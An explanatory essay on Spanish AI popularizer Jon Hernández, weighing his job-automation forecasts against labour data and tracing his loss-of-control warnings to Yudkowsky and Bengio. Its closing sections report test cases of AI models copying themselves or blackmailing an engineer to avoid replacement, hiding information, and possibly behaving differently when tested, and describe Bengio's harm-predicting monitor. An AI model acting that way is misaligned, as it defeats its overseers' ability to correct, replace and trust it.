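# Jon Hernández and the Spanish-language debate about the future of AI

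## Who Jon Hernández is and how he reaches his audience

Jon Hernández is a Spanish popularizer, or *divulgador*, of artificial intelligence (AI). The term implies no research credentials, and Hernández claims none. He runs the YouTube channel *La Inteligencia Artificial* and a podcast of the same name, gives talks, advises companies, and directs a master's course in AI at BIG school, an online business school. Planeta, the publisher of his first book, *La hostIA que viene* (2026), reports in the book's press sheet that he likes to call himself a normal person who saw early that AI would change society and decided to study it.

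Hernández regularly uses several terms from the wider AI debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. For example, an agent can find flights, compare them and book one, rather than just answer a question about them as a chatbot would.

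### From photography to AI

Hernández worked as a photographer before he turned to AI. In *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo*, an interview for the Argentine news site Infobae, Morales (2026) writes that he began reading about AI in 2023, prompted by an article in *Time* magazine by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He opened his channel that year and sold all his cameras roughly a year later. "It was not a voluntary change", he told Morales, but he didn't see himself as fleeing either. He had planned to be the photographer who used AI to take work from other photographers.

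So he came to the subject as a user, and he still tells its history as one. When asked what had surprised him most, he picked December 2025, when, in Morales's paraphrase, models began to use tools and agents were truly born. This history is imprecise, since ChatGPT already had plug-ins for outside tools in 2023. The date is more plausible as the time when agents became useful to him, because in January and February 2026 he built his own with the program OpenClaw, stopped using ChatGPT and Claude, and went back to them once their makers had added similar functions.

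The book came out on 27 May 2026. Its title is a pun on *hostia*, which means the communion wafer and, colloquially, a hard blow. The capitals *IA* are the Spanish initials for artificial intelligence. The title translates roughly as "The wallop that's coming", which loses the pun. In its blurb, Planeta explains the pun with the phrase *la hostia que se nos viene encima*, the blow about to land on us, and promises the reader incredible benefits along with the reasons to worry.

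### How many people he reaches

The only firm figure for Hernández's audience is his YouTube subscriber count. Morales put it above 800,000 on 27 October 2026, and Hadad (2026), in *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*, gave the same figure on 13 November. Both write for Infobae and probably took the figure from the channel's public counter, so the two reports count as one observation. Planeta's press sheet for Hernández's book credits the channel with "millions" of monthly visits but gives no month or method, and the publisher has a commercial incentive to exaggerate. There are no reliable, dated figures for his Instagram, TikTok or podcast audiences. There is also no breakdown by country, which is a significant gap because he addresses both Spain and Latin America.

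All such figures are poor measures of reach, the number of people who see or hear a message. Subscribers are accounts that have signed up to a channel and not cancelled, and many of them never watch. Each platform has its own rule for how much of a video must play before it counts as a view. Followers on Instagram and TikTok are like subscribers, but both apps also show clips to people who don't follow the account, so follower counts can be far above or far below the real audience. A podcast download shows that a file reached a device, whether or not anyone listened.

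Adding these numbers together would not give a meaningful total, because someone who subscribes on YouTube, follows on Instagram and watches ten videos in a month would be counted twelve times. Subscriber and follower counts are also running totals, while views accumulate for as long as a video stays online.

### How he talks

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of Hernández's videos. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz (2022) examined Spanish science communicators in *Influencers de ciencia en YouTube*, but that was a year before he started. Until someone codes his clips for length, opening line and sources, any description of his typical short video would be guesswork.

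Hernández has covered news from the beginning. He told Hadad that in 2023 he was already reporting on scientists who thought the field was going too fast. He also interviews researchers and business people, and appears as a guest on other people's podcasts. Most of his remarks quoted in the press come from these guest appearances and similar interviews with him.

In those conversations he speaks informally. On the podcast *Roca Project*, he complained that people treat ChatGPT like a monkey tied to the desk and throw it the chores they don't want, according to the Argentine business daily El Cronista. He said they should treat it as a *coworker*, or even a *co-founder*. In an interview quoted in Genbeta's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), he said one reason firms are slow to adopt AI is that "your boss is a dinosaur". He also swears. He told Morales "les hemos jodido" ("we've screwed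 them") when talking about young people who studied programming because adults told them to.

Hernández likes to explain AI with concrete comparisons. He illustrates its slow spread with firms that still don't use Excel and couriers who still want a signature on paper. He illustrates its inevitability with the printing press, saying that the cities that adopted it first grew 60% faster than the rest. Morales traces that figure to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's work on the years 1500 to 1600. The printing press comparison is memorable, but it doesn't quite fit Hernández's purpose. He is advising individual workers, whereas Dittmar measured the growth of cities, which can prosper even as their copyists lose their work.

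He is less interested in how the technology works. He told Morales that trying to understand why it works is a waste of time, because tomorrow it will work differently. He recommends asking how it affects you and how you can get something out of it. *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*, a 2026 piece from the Basque research centre Tecnalia, presents the same outlook in its title, that the future belongs to whoever directs AI best, not to whoever knows most about it. Hernández's own master's course departs from this a little, with an introductory unit under his name on what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) are and how they work.

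This is a defensible choice for an audience of office workers who want advice they can apply at work right away. But it limits what he can offer them, because learning to use the tools doesn't help them judge forecasts about how the tools will develop.

### From a podcast to a headline

Many people will learn of Hernández from a headline and never watch one of his videos. The article published by the Spanish technology site Genbeta on 9 November 2026 lets us trace fairly closely how that happens.

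Hernández spoke at length on Uri Sabat's podcast, *La fórmula del éxito*. Genbeta links to the recording at 2:04:33 and quotes his prediction that in two years anyone who isn't fluent in AI will be "fuera del mercado laboral" (out of the labour market).

Genbeta then built a short article around the remark and included several qualifications in the text. Hernández was talking only about Spain and thought the change might come sooner elsewhere. He excluded jobs that don't involve a computer. Genbeta adds that the two-year timeline is his personal forecast.

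None of that appears in the headline, which quotes Hernández as saying that within two years fluent use of AI "determinará quién conserva un puesto de trabajo" (will determine who keeps a job). Unless he used that phrase elsewhere in the interview, an editor rewrote his words but kept the quotation marks. The headline version is slightly milder than the original and stiffer, closer to a consultancy report than to the speech of a man who calls bosses dinosaurs. It also omits the reference to Spain and the exception for work away from a computer.

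His title changes as well. He is an "experto en IA" in the headline, a *divulgador* in the line below it and in the first sentence of the text, and an "especialista" further down. The title with the most authority is therefore in the headline, where most people will look. Genbeta's buttons for sharing the article on X and by email fill in the headline automatically, so readers who use them share the word "experto" and the reworded quotation without the caveats.

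A few days earlier the Argentine site El Destape had gone further. *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), filed under "Frases" (quotations), has him saying in the headline that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred. But in the fuller quotation lower down, Hernández attributes the idea to "científicos muy importantes" (very important scientists). The headline therefore presents a popularizer relaying scientists' views as an expert making his own forecast.

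Some of the bold claims come from Hernández himself rather than from headline writers. In the same article he says, without citing a scientist, that in ten years "we cure all diseases", then within a sentence or so softens this to curing or at least treating them.

El Cronista's piece on the *Roca Project* interview covers a modest subject, the mistake of using ChatGPT as if it were Google. It quotes Hernández at some length and keeps his reasoning intact. The only problem is that it calls him an expert five times and never a *divulgador*.

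Public radio also introduced him as an expert in AI, in RTVE's *'La hostIA que viene', amigos de lo ajeno y un cinemista*, the programme page for a book interview of 7 June 2026. The summary at the top of the page mistakenly calls him Jon Fernández, the name of a video-game contributor to the same episode.

The label "experto en IA" ("AI expert") tells a reader little about Hernández, because the press also gives it to people with very different backgrounds. *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero el objetivo* (Portillo, 2026) used it on 15 September for Julio Gonzalo, a full professor at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, whom the radio station Onda Cero had invited to discuss the race to superintelligence. A professor and a former photographer can both be worth hearing on AI, but for different things, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

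Hernández's own side isn't responsible for inflating his credentials. BIG school, which has the strongest motive to do so, lists him in its brochure as "Divulgador de IA" (AI popularizer). Tecnalia and both Infobae interviewers use the same word.

### Latin America

His best-documented appearance across the Atlantic was in Mendoza, in western Argentina, on 24 September 2026. More than 1,200 business people attended a summit on AI for small and medium-sized firms, according to Devia, in *La clave según un referente mundial*, for the local site MDZ. Devia presents Hernández as the star of the day, and the headline goes further, calling him a "referente mundial", or world authority. Sbrocco, in *IA para Pymes*, for the Mendoza newspaper Los Andes, describes him as one of the main speakers, covering productivity, agents, jobs and coming changes for companies. Hernández told the audience that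 they didn't need to follow every technical development and offered two main ideas for filtering the news, probably the same two questions he gave Morales a month later.

His audience had already heard the message. The guests included figures from local industry, provincial officials and the heads of business chambers, according to Laciar in *Somos Pymes en fotos*. The province's production minister told the same summit that AI "is not optional", a line Sbrocco put in the headline of *Rodolfo Vargas Arizu en Summit de Somos Pymes*. If a Mendoza firm bought AI software that October, it would be impossible to tell which speaker, if any, had persuaded it.

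The two Infobae interviews followed in the autumn. Hadad's was an episode of *La Fórmula Podcast*, an Infobae programme unrelated to Sabat's *La fórmula del éxito*. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar and Genbeta's article appeared four days before Hadad's interview. According to Morales's interview, Hernández finds Latin America more alert to AI than Europe.

That may be true, but his travels are weak evidence for it. The people he meets on a speaking trip have chosen to spend a day hearing about AI, and a similar audience in Europe would also seem alert to it. A proper comparison would need surveys of how firms and workers in both regions use the technology. The evidence of his reach in Latin America also comes mostly from Argentina, and consists of a summit in Mendoza and coverage by Argentine media. Infobae does have readers across the region, with separate editions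 for Mexico, Colombia and Peru, but it is unknown how many of them watch him.

### What he sells

Hernández earns money from the subject he explains. Planeta's press sheet lists talks, courses, and advice to companies and professionals, and he now earns royalties from the book too. The master's is the best documented of these activities. BIG school's *Plan de estudios Máster de inteligencia artificial* (2025) lists more than 240 hours of material for €1,997 in three instalments, or €1,797 in one payment. The school promises results in "only 3 months" and requires no previous experience. It issues its own diploma, and students who also want one from the Universidad Isabel I pay another €121.

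Hernández directs the programme, and his name is on ten of its units. Most of those cover particular products or types of tool, with 22 lessons on ChatGPT, 11 on Claude, 9 on Gemini and 10 on agents in ChatGPT. The consultant Mamen Blanco teaches the unit on the labour market, the subject that gets Hernández into headlines.

Hernández has a clear conflict of interest. The brochure ends with the pitch "Become the AI specialist companies are looking for", and people who believe they have two years to become fluent in AI are likely customers for a course. It is unclear how much he gains from each enrolment, because the brochure doesn't disclose whether he receives a salary, a fee or a share.

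Charging for his teaching doesn't make his forecasts false or show that he is insincere. Whether employers are getting rid of people who can't use AI is a question for labour statistics. The advice he sells is much the same as the plan he says he once had for himself, to get ahead of other photographers by using AI.

Hernández's financial interest ought to make listeners careful about the remedy he offers. Many people with nothing to sell also think AI will disrupt office work. But his claims that the disruption has a deadline, and that a few months of training in today's tools is a good way to meet it, bring in students. Those claims fit poorly with his own remark that the technology will work differently tomorrow. His warnings about AI escaping human control are less closely tied to his income. They may help to sell books and fill halls, but the master's has no unit on the subject.

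Readers can only make this allowance if they know that Hernández runs a course. Hadad mentions it in her short biography of him, but Genbeta leaves it out of an article about how people without AI skills will soon be out of work.

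## What he says about jobs and automation

Hernández bases his advice about work on the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for. He argues that AI can do, or soon will do, most of the work people do at a computer, but that companies are slow to adopt it because of cost, culture and their managers. He expects the delay to last about two more years in Spain. After that, he says, people without AI fluency, his term for being able to use AI well in one's own work, will struggle to get hired, except in jobs that don't involve a computer.

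Hernández presents the adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task, as lucky for workers. Genbeta quotes him as saying that if you know little about AI, you are lucky that your boss knows less, because a boss who knew what Hernández knows would already have replaced you.

In the interview Morales published two weeks earlier, Hernández instead says you are more likely to lose your job because your boss is an AI "negacionista" (denier) than because your boss is in favour of it, and that layoffs will fall on companies that failed to apply it. Both remarks can be true at different times. A manager who ignores AI keeps everyone on until a competitor who uses it takes the customers. But then being good with AI protects workers less than he suggests, because their firm can still go under. They would at least be better placed to find another job, as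 he would probably answer.

He sums up his advice in the line Morales used as a headline, that people should be more afraid of losing their jobs for not using AI than for using it. He applies this to every age group, asking 20-year-olds not to let what they have already invested in a career hold them back and telling 45-year-olds not to ignore the change, since even people of 60 will feel it. In its blurb for Hernández's book, Planeta makes the stronger claim that AI is already replacing jobs and leaving millions of people "fuera del sistema" (outside the system), but gives no source for the number.

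It is less clear what counts as fluent. His most useful example, which he gave Tecnalia, is asking an AI to research a subject, compare the options, read dozens of sources and write a report that helps you choose software, an investment or a strategy. He said this used to take hours, days or even a team. Genbeta adds, apparently as its own view rather than his, that the skill includes picking the right task, supplying the data and checking the result. Both descriptions are sensible, but neither defines the point at which someone becomes fluent, which his forecast depends on.

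An opinion column in Invertia (2026) describes technology companies, especially in the United States, that measure and reward their staff's use of AI and in some cases count it in performance reviews and hiring. That supports Hernández's premise for one industry, but it is little evidence about other workplaces, such as an accountancy office in Zaragoza.

### Two forecasts with dates

Hernández made the earlier forecast in an interview with the Spanish newspaper 20 Minutos, which El Cronista repeated. He said that in 2026 any job done with a computer "podrá ser reemplazado" (could be replaced) by AI. He probably said this in 2025, since he also spoke of AI matching human quality in any remote job within about a year. He conceded that AI couldn't yet do anybody's job.

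"Could be replaced" is a claim about what AI can do. An AI system might be able to do a job for years before an employer uses it for that job, because the employer has to trust the system, pay for it, connect it to company records and answer for its mistakes. But Hernández moved quickly from what AI can do to what would happen to jobs. In the same interview, he said that remote jobs in customer service, technical support, content writing and administration could disappear in less than a year. He said the transition would be inevitable if AI could do the work faster and without errors.

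With 2026 nearly over, the claim about AI's ability is still hard to settle. AI has become far better at computer work since he made it, so he was right about the direction, but "any" job is a very demanding standard and nobody has tested them all. El Español's *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos* (2026), a September opinion article, states that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task. That describes how employers use AI, so it doesn't show what AI could do if they gave it every task. It is much easier to check whether whole categories of remote work have disappeared, and they haven't.

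The later forecast, the two-year deadline of November 2026, uses "will", and nobody can check it before late 2028. Genbeta's account contains two versions of it. In the first, people who aren't fluent in AI will be out of the labour market altogether, and in the second, further down, they will find it hard to get hired. The milder version could still be right even if a 58-year-old bookkeeper who never uses AI kept her job until she retired. A fair test would compare Spanish office workers who use AI well with similar ones who don't, and look separately at who kept a job and who found one. If most of the non-users still have office jobs, the stronger version has failed.

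The two dates are consistent if AI becomes able to do the work in 2026 and Spanish firms catch up by 2028. But El Cronista's account of the earlier interview mentions only companies seeking efficiency, not an adoption lag. Hernández has also changed his advice. In the earlier interview he advised remote workers to train in areas that were harder to automate and to rely on creativity, empathy and complex problem-solving, whereas he now tells them to learn AI. Adding the lag makes his argument more realistic, but it also gives him an excuse for any forecast that comes true late.

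### What has happened to employment

The best data come from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. Within each age group, they compared occupations by exposure to AI (roughly, how much of the work AI can do or help with). They found no evidence of economy-wide job displacement. GPA's news summary of the study, *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), reports that US employment has grown by around 6% since late 2022 and has also grown in the most exposed occupations.

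Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. If employment among the less exposed group had gone from 100 to 110, for example, employment among the exposed group would have gone from 100 to about 89, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the gap for the young has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

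Customer service, the first job on Hernández's list, shows the same split. A review of the evidence by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that employment has fallen among young customer service representatives but has held steady or risen among older ones. So the occupation has survived the year in which he thought it might disappear. His prediction about interns has held up much better. He told 20 Minutos that the first wave would hit them, because companies give them the simplest and most automatable tasks.

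AI may not be the whole cause. SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, when rising interest rates were already squeezing technology firms. Brookings explains that studies of this type measure how employment trends correlate with an occupation's exposure to AI, and correlation alone can't rule out other causes. But the gap has widened steadily since 2022, which is harder to blame on that year's interest rates.

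In Spain, the business daily Expansión (2026) reports that companies tend to let juniors' contracts lapse or stop hiring new ones, rather than dismiss them, and give the work to a middle manager with AI support. Cabrales (2026), in *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación*, likewise argues that AI reorganises tasks more than it eliminates jobs, while favouring senior staff and making it harder for juniors to get hired. Both accounts fit the milder version of Hernández's forecast, about who gets hired, better than the one about who ends up outside the labour market.

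None of this evidence tests fluency, because payroll records show a worker's age and occupation but not how well she uses AI. The age pattern is a little awkward for Hernández, since 23-year-olds are probably as comfortable with chatbots as older workers, yet they are the ones missing out on jobs. He could reply that being comfortable with AI isn't the same as being fluent in it, and that experienced workers get more out of it because they can tell a good result from a bad one. If so, much of what protects them is their experience, which a beginner can't get from a course.

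The evidence for Latin America is much thinner. *Voces del cambio* (2025), a report on generative AI and work in the region, records a favourable attitude to AI and a low perceived threat to jobs, but these perceptions are a poor substitute for payroll data. The report also discusses pressure on wages as AI makes occupations easier to enter. The wage pressure deserves more attention than Hernández gives it, because a worker can become fluent with AI tools, keep her job and still earn less if those tools let many more people do the same work.

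### How fast companies change

The two-year deadline depends on Spanish companies, but some of the most detailed recent figures are French. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83% among those with at least 1,000. Only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains, which is about one in five of all firms.

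Those numbers support the idea of a lag, but one that comes after firms adopt AI. Hernández blames bosses who won't adopt it, whereas most of these bosses had done so, at least experimentally, and were still waiting for results. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now turning AI into lasting improvements in how a firm is organised. Employees fluent in AI would help with that, but they can't redesign a company's procedures on their own. Over the next three years, the French firms expected larger productivity gains and a "moderately negative" effect on employment, a milder forecast than a cliff edge in two years.

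A separate survey of euro-area firms fits Hernández's view better. In manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, 2026), which is roughly consistent with his remark about the denier boss. But firms that are already growing can also afford more AI, so the AI may not be causing the growth. And if these firms grow by taking customers from slower rivals, total employment could still fall.

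Genbeta says that more and more companies in Spain are adopting AI, and links to a survey by INE, the national statistics office, for 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The survey is too old to show whether a 2028 deadline is realistic. A count of firms that use AI is also the wrong measure, because a company with one chatbot subscription counts the same as one that has automated its invoicing. Economists who study Spain tend to use longer horizons. *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) combines Spanish labour market data with estimates of occupational exposure and experiments on productivity, and looks at the effects expected between 2025 and 2035.

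The two-year prediction may prove right for some offices, but no published method supports it for Spain as a whole.

### The printing press

Hernández quotes the 60% figure in his printing-press comparison more or less correctly. It comes from Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) and refers to population growth. Dittmar compared European cities where printers had set up presses by 1500 with otherwise similar cities where they hadn't, and followed both groups to 1600.

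So the study is decent evidence that a place can gain a lot by adopting an information technology early. The finding might also apply to companies, and so to his claim that layoffs will fall on the ones that lag behind. But it can't show how the copyists fared, since cities of that period grew largely because people moved in. A study of jobs would have to follow the copyists themselves and compare those who learned to print with those who didn't.

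Dittmar also used a very different timescale, measuring growth over a hundred years, beginning half a century after Gutenberg. Growth over that period could still include a bad decade, which is what a 45-year-old worker wants to know about.

### Ten workers and fifteen units

A group of workers can lose jobs even if all of them become fluent in AI. Suppose ten people each produce one unit of work, and fluency doubles their output. The lower cost attracts more customers, and demand rises from ten units to fifteen. The firm can then cut the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, even though everyone followed Hernández's advice.

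Now suppose only six of the ten become fluent. They produce twelve units, three of the others produce the remaining three, and the firm lets one person go, presumably one of the four who didn't learn. Here fluency decides who stays, as he says it will, but it protects the six because some of their colleagues don't have it. Once all ten are fluent, the firm has to choose on some other basis and let more people go.

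Demand could grow more than that. At twenty units the firm needs all ten workers again, and at twenty-four it needs twelve. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes the same two possibilities, that AI replaces workers whose tasks it can automate or that it raises productivity and therefore demand for labour. It finds that studies can't yet determine the total effect. It also warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

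Productivity usually raises demand by making things cheaper, but in their French survey, Genre and Parpais found that firms don't expect AI to significantly lower their selling prices. If the firms are right, the extra customers may not come, at least not in the next three years. The money the firms save could still create jobs elsewhere when someone spends it, but not necessarily for the people who lost theirs.

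### How long fluency lasts

Hernández's own view of the technology raises a harder problem for his advice. When Tecnalia asked him which abilities still depend exclusively on human judgement, he said he didn't think many would do so for ever, because every time we draw a red line, AI eats it up. Directing AI well is also an ability, so the same could happen to it. Employers have reason to pay for it as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone. After that, the person only slows the system down.

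The trouble may start well before that point. If one person directing a group of agents can produce ten units, the firm in the example needs 1.5 people to produce fifteen. Someone still directs the AI, as Hernández says, but the firm no longer needs most of its ten people.

His best reply is scattered across other interviews. He told Morales that you can adopt AI first, "con una ventaja competitiva" (with a competitive advantage), or later, dragged along by the tide. That promises only a head start. In the Hadad interview, he paired learning AI with finding new ways to add value, and what he tells 20-year-olds about not clinging to past investments also applies to skill with this year's chatbots. On this reading, fluency is a habit of relearning, and it is worth having even if each round of relearning helps for only a few years. That is reasonable advice, and cheap to follow with a free chatbot.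 It is also much more modest than telling people that fluency will decide whether they have a place in the labour market.

In the 20 Minutos interview, he hinted at a more lasting protection from automation when he said he would think twice about leaving his children with a robot nanny. However capable the robot is, childcare can be automated only as far as parents will accept. Work of that kind could outlast any advantage from being good with ChatGPT, and most of it is in jobs that his deadline already leaves out.

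## What he says about AGI and losing control, and where the ideas come from

Hernández's three main warnings about AI itself are that its makers don't understand what they are building, that it is advancing faster than the rules for it, and that an AI may one day refuse to obey. Hadad took her headline from the first, "Estamos creando una tecnología que no entendemos" (we are creating a technology we don't understand). She adds that he spoke about threats to cybersecurity and why he thinks this is a decisive moment for humanity. The third warning comes from his book, where, according to Morales, he asks what will happen on the day an AI refuses to obey.

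In a trivial sense that day has already come, because developers train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb recipes. The worrying case is an AI that refuses something its developers want it to do, above all an order to stop, and is capable enough that they can't make it comply.

His complaint about regulation is also rather broad, at least for listeners in Spain. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't stop them from training more powerful ones. Hernández could mean that these duties are too weak or that legislators will always be slower than the labs, and each problem would need a different remedy.

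Hernández does not seem to have given a date for AGI, an estimate of the risk of extinction, or a plain answer on whether development should slow down in print, though he may have given all of them on his channel. The press has printed only hints. His old forecast that AI would match people in any remote job within about a year comes close to a prediction of AGI, although he was talking about employment. El Destape printed remarks in which he called AI's progress an "evolución exponencial" and said humans are bad at managing such things. He was explaining why he thinks curing every disease in ten years sounds mad but isn't. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that nobody can control, which could also arrive sooner than people expect.

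In November, Hadad asked Hernández why leading figures in AI had begun to voice distrust of the technology. He answered that the worry had gone viral but wasn't new, and recalled scientists in 2023 who thought the work was going too fast. He was reporting other people's views. He could share them and still oppose a halt, because it would delay the cures he expects.

### The essay in *Time*

The article that Hernández names as his starting point, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, takes a much clearer position. *Time* published it on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He didn't sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little.

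Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, or how to read its aims from the enormous arrays of numbers inside it. If it was much cleverer than people and didn't care about them, it would use the world's resources for its own ends, including the atoms in their bodies, even if it didn't hate them. People would lose any fight against it, as the 11th century would lose to the 21st, and they couldn't count on keeping it inside a computer, since it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He therefore thought that the most likely result of building such an AI under anything like current conditions was the death of everyone on Earth.

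He demanded an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of advanced chips, and limit the computing power used for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, and the essay became notorious for this proposal.

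The argument makes a stronger case that disaster is possible than that it is the most likely outcome. Even if nobody can now tell what an AI's aims are, those aims might be tolerable, or researchers might learn to identify them before it is too late. Yudkowsky thinks learning to do so would take far longer than building the AI, and he and more moderate researchers disagree mostly about which will happen first.

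Hernández keeps the first step of Yudkowsky's argument when he says that we don't understand the technology. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a later book with Yudkowsky, discussed the same idea in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast about AIs that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers write the training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers. Engineers don't choose those numbers, so they can't say exactly why the system behaves as it does.

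Hernández has dropped the idea of a ban, or at least he doesn't make it his message. By his own account, he read an essay about AI killing everyone and planned to use AI to take work from other photographers. Morales sums up his conversation with Hernández as the view that AI is an advantage to seize before everyone else, rather than a threat to dodge. In its blurb for Hernández's book, Planeta calls adapting to AI "una obligación".

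### Whether the two positions conflict

Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban and Hernández's advice to learn the tools conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky was writing about what governments should do, while Hernández mostly talks about what individuals should do in their everyday work. A photographer who refuses to use AI doesn't delay any training run, so she can want a ban and still learn the tools.

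This defence works less well for Hernández, who can't claim to be only one customer. He advises hundreds of thousands of people and speaks to halls full of business owners, and their subscriptions help to pay for the next generation of models, though the share he brings in must be tiny.

The printing-press comparison is a bigger problem. Hernández argues that nobody can escape AI, because every city eventually adopted the press. If that also holds for superintelligence, a ban is hopeless and the dangers he warns about have no remedy. But the cities were adopting a machine that already existed. Yudkowsky wanted to stop companies from training new and more powerful systems, which would still let an accountant in Seville use an old one. Hernández could support such a ban without changing his career advice, as long as he stopped treating the whole technology as inevitable.

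Hernández could keep some of his hopes for medicine under Yudkowsky's proposed ban. Yudkowsky wrote that he might make one exception, for AIs trained only on biology problems and kept well below the ability to talk or plan, but that he would drop it at once if it complicated the ban.

His advice not to study how AI works is also hard to reconcile with his warnings. Someone who follows that advice can't judge how serious the risk of losing control is, and has to trust Hernández or his guests.

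### Bengio's tiger in Colombia

One of those guests was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. He spoke to Hernández on 8 May 2026. Carlos José Guarnizo then discussed that interview and Geoffrey Hinton's interview with Gustavo Entrala in *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay for Colombia's Corporación Latinoamericana Sur. Guarnizo says AI helped him write the essay, and gives this as an example of machines taking over intellectual work.

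In the essay, Bengio compares training advanced AI to raising a tiger cub. Guarnizo explains that a tiger is dangerous if its abilities exceed our power to control it, even if it hates no one. Bengio had used the same image in January, on a World Economic Forum podcast recorded at Davos, but there he stressed uncertainty. He said engineers choose an AI's experiences but not its reactions, so they are like someone with a cute cub who can't tell whether it will grow up to be dangerous or friendly.

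The two versions are compatible, but Guarnizo's is darker because his tiger is dangerous whatever its temper. He also writes that every intelligence wants to develop secondary goals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. At Davos, Bengio was slightly more cautious, saying that "almost every entity" wants to preserve itself and that almost any mission requires self-preservation. He may have been blunter with Hernández, so the difference may not come entirely from the essay.

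Guarnizo explains Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed remedy, less well. He describes it as AI that recognises uncertainty, checks information and approaches reality honestly, and he offers it as an answer to the fake images and mass-produced persuasion that threaten democracy. From this description, a reader could reasonably conclude that Bengio wants to build a fact-checking tool.

Bengio wants the honesty mainly so that people can control other AI systems. Today's models learn to predict what a person would write, and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio's model would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that labels in the training text would separate things people said from firm facts, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements. If many people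 wrote that the Earth is flat, the model should infer that those people hold a false belief. It would give a probability for each claim and indicate how far to trust that probability.

Bengio argues that such a predictor would have no goals, just as a weather model forecasts rain without trying to cause it. People could therefore use it to check an AI agent they don't trust. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the system blocks the action if the chance is above a limit people have chosen. Suppose the limit is 1% and an agent is about to run a command on a hospital database. If the predictor puts the chance of wiping patient records at 4%, the command doesn't run. Bengio now believes he can also turn the predictor into an agent with the same safety guarantees.

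All this depends on the predictor being right about unfamiliar situations, where a mistake would matter most. 80,000 Hours reports that critics doubt the method would be as reliable in practice and think it may come too late. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would need billions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, asked why companies weren't investing more if the approach could make AI more capable, as Bengio thinks it might. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems.

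Guarnizo also leaves out Bengio's change in mood. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because he thinks he has found a way to build AI without hidden goals. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate". Guarnizo does tell readers not to take the two scientists for mere pessimists, but the reason he gives is that both see great benefits in AI for medicine and energy.

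That optimism has limits. On 12 May, *Fortune* was still running the warning, with a ten-year horizon in the headline, in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable. But he now sees a technical way to avoid losing control by accident, so he thinks a dictatorship built by a small group using AI is probably the more likely danger. He therefore wants international agreements, ways to verify them, and several countries sharing control of the strongest systems. Guarnizo writes about the arms race between companies and powers, but concludes that the future depends on the ethical depth of the people who create the machines. Bengio instead bases his politics on the expectation that people will compete and some will abuse whatever power they get.

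Hernández himself barely appears in the essay. Guarnizo gives his name and the date of the interview, but none of his questions or opinions.

### Whether AI already acts against instructions

According to Guarnizo, Bengio told Hernández that there is already evidence of AI systems acting against human instructions and hiding information. At Davos, Bengio described experiments in which AI systems learned that a new version would replace them, and some copied themselves to other computers or tried to blackmail the engineer in charge. Goldman notes that the blackmail came from tests by Anthropic on its own Claude model. Researchers set up those situations to see what the model would do, so the tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

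Such tests are also hard to interpret. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that today's systems can probably detect when someone is testing them, so a model that seems honest may only be pretending. A model could also seem more dangerous than it is, if it turns to blackmail because it has detected that the scene is staged and treats it as a story.

At Davos, Bengio offered two possible reasons for the behaviour. Models learn by imitating people, so they may pick up the human wish to survive. Or they may be pursuing the task people gave them, which they can't finish once a new version has replaced them.

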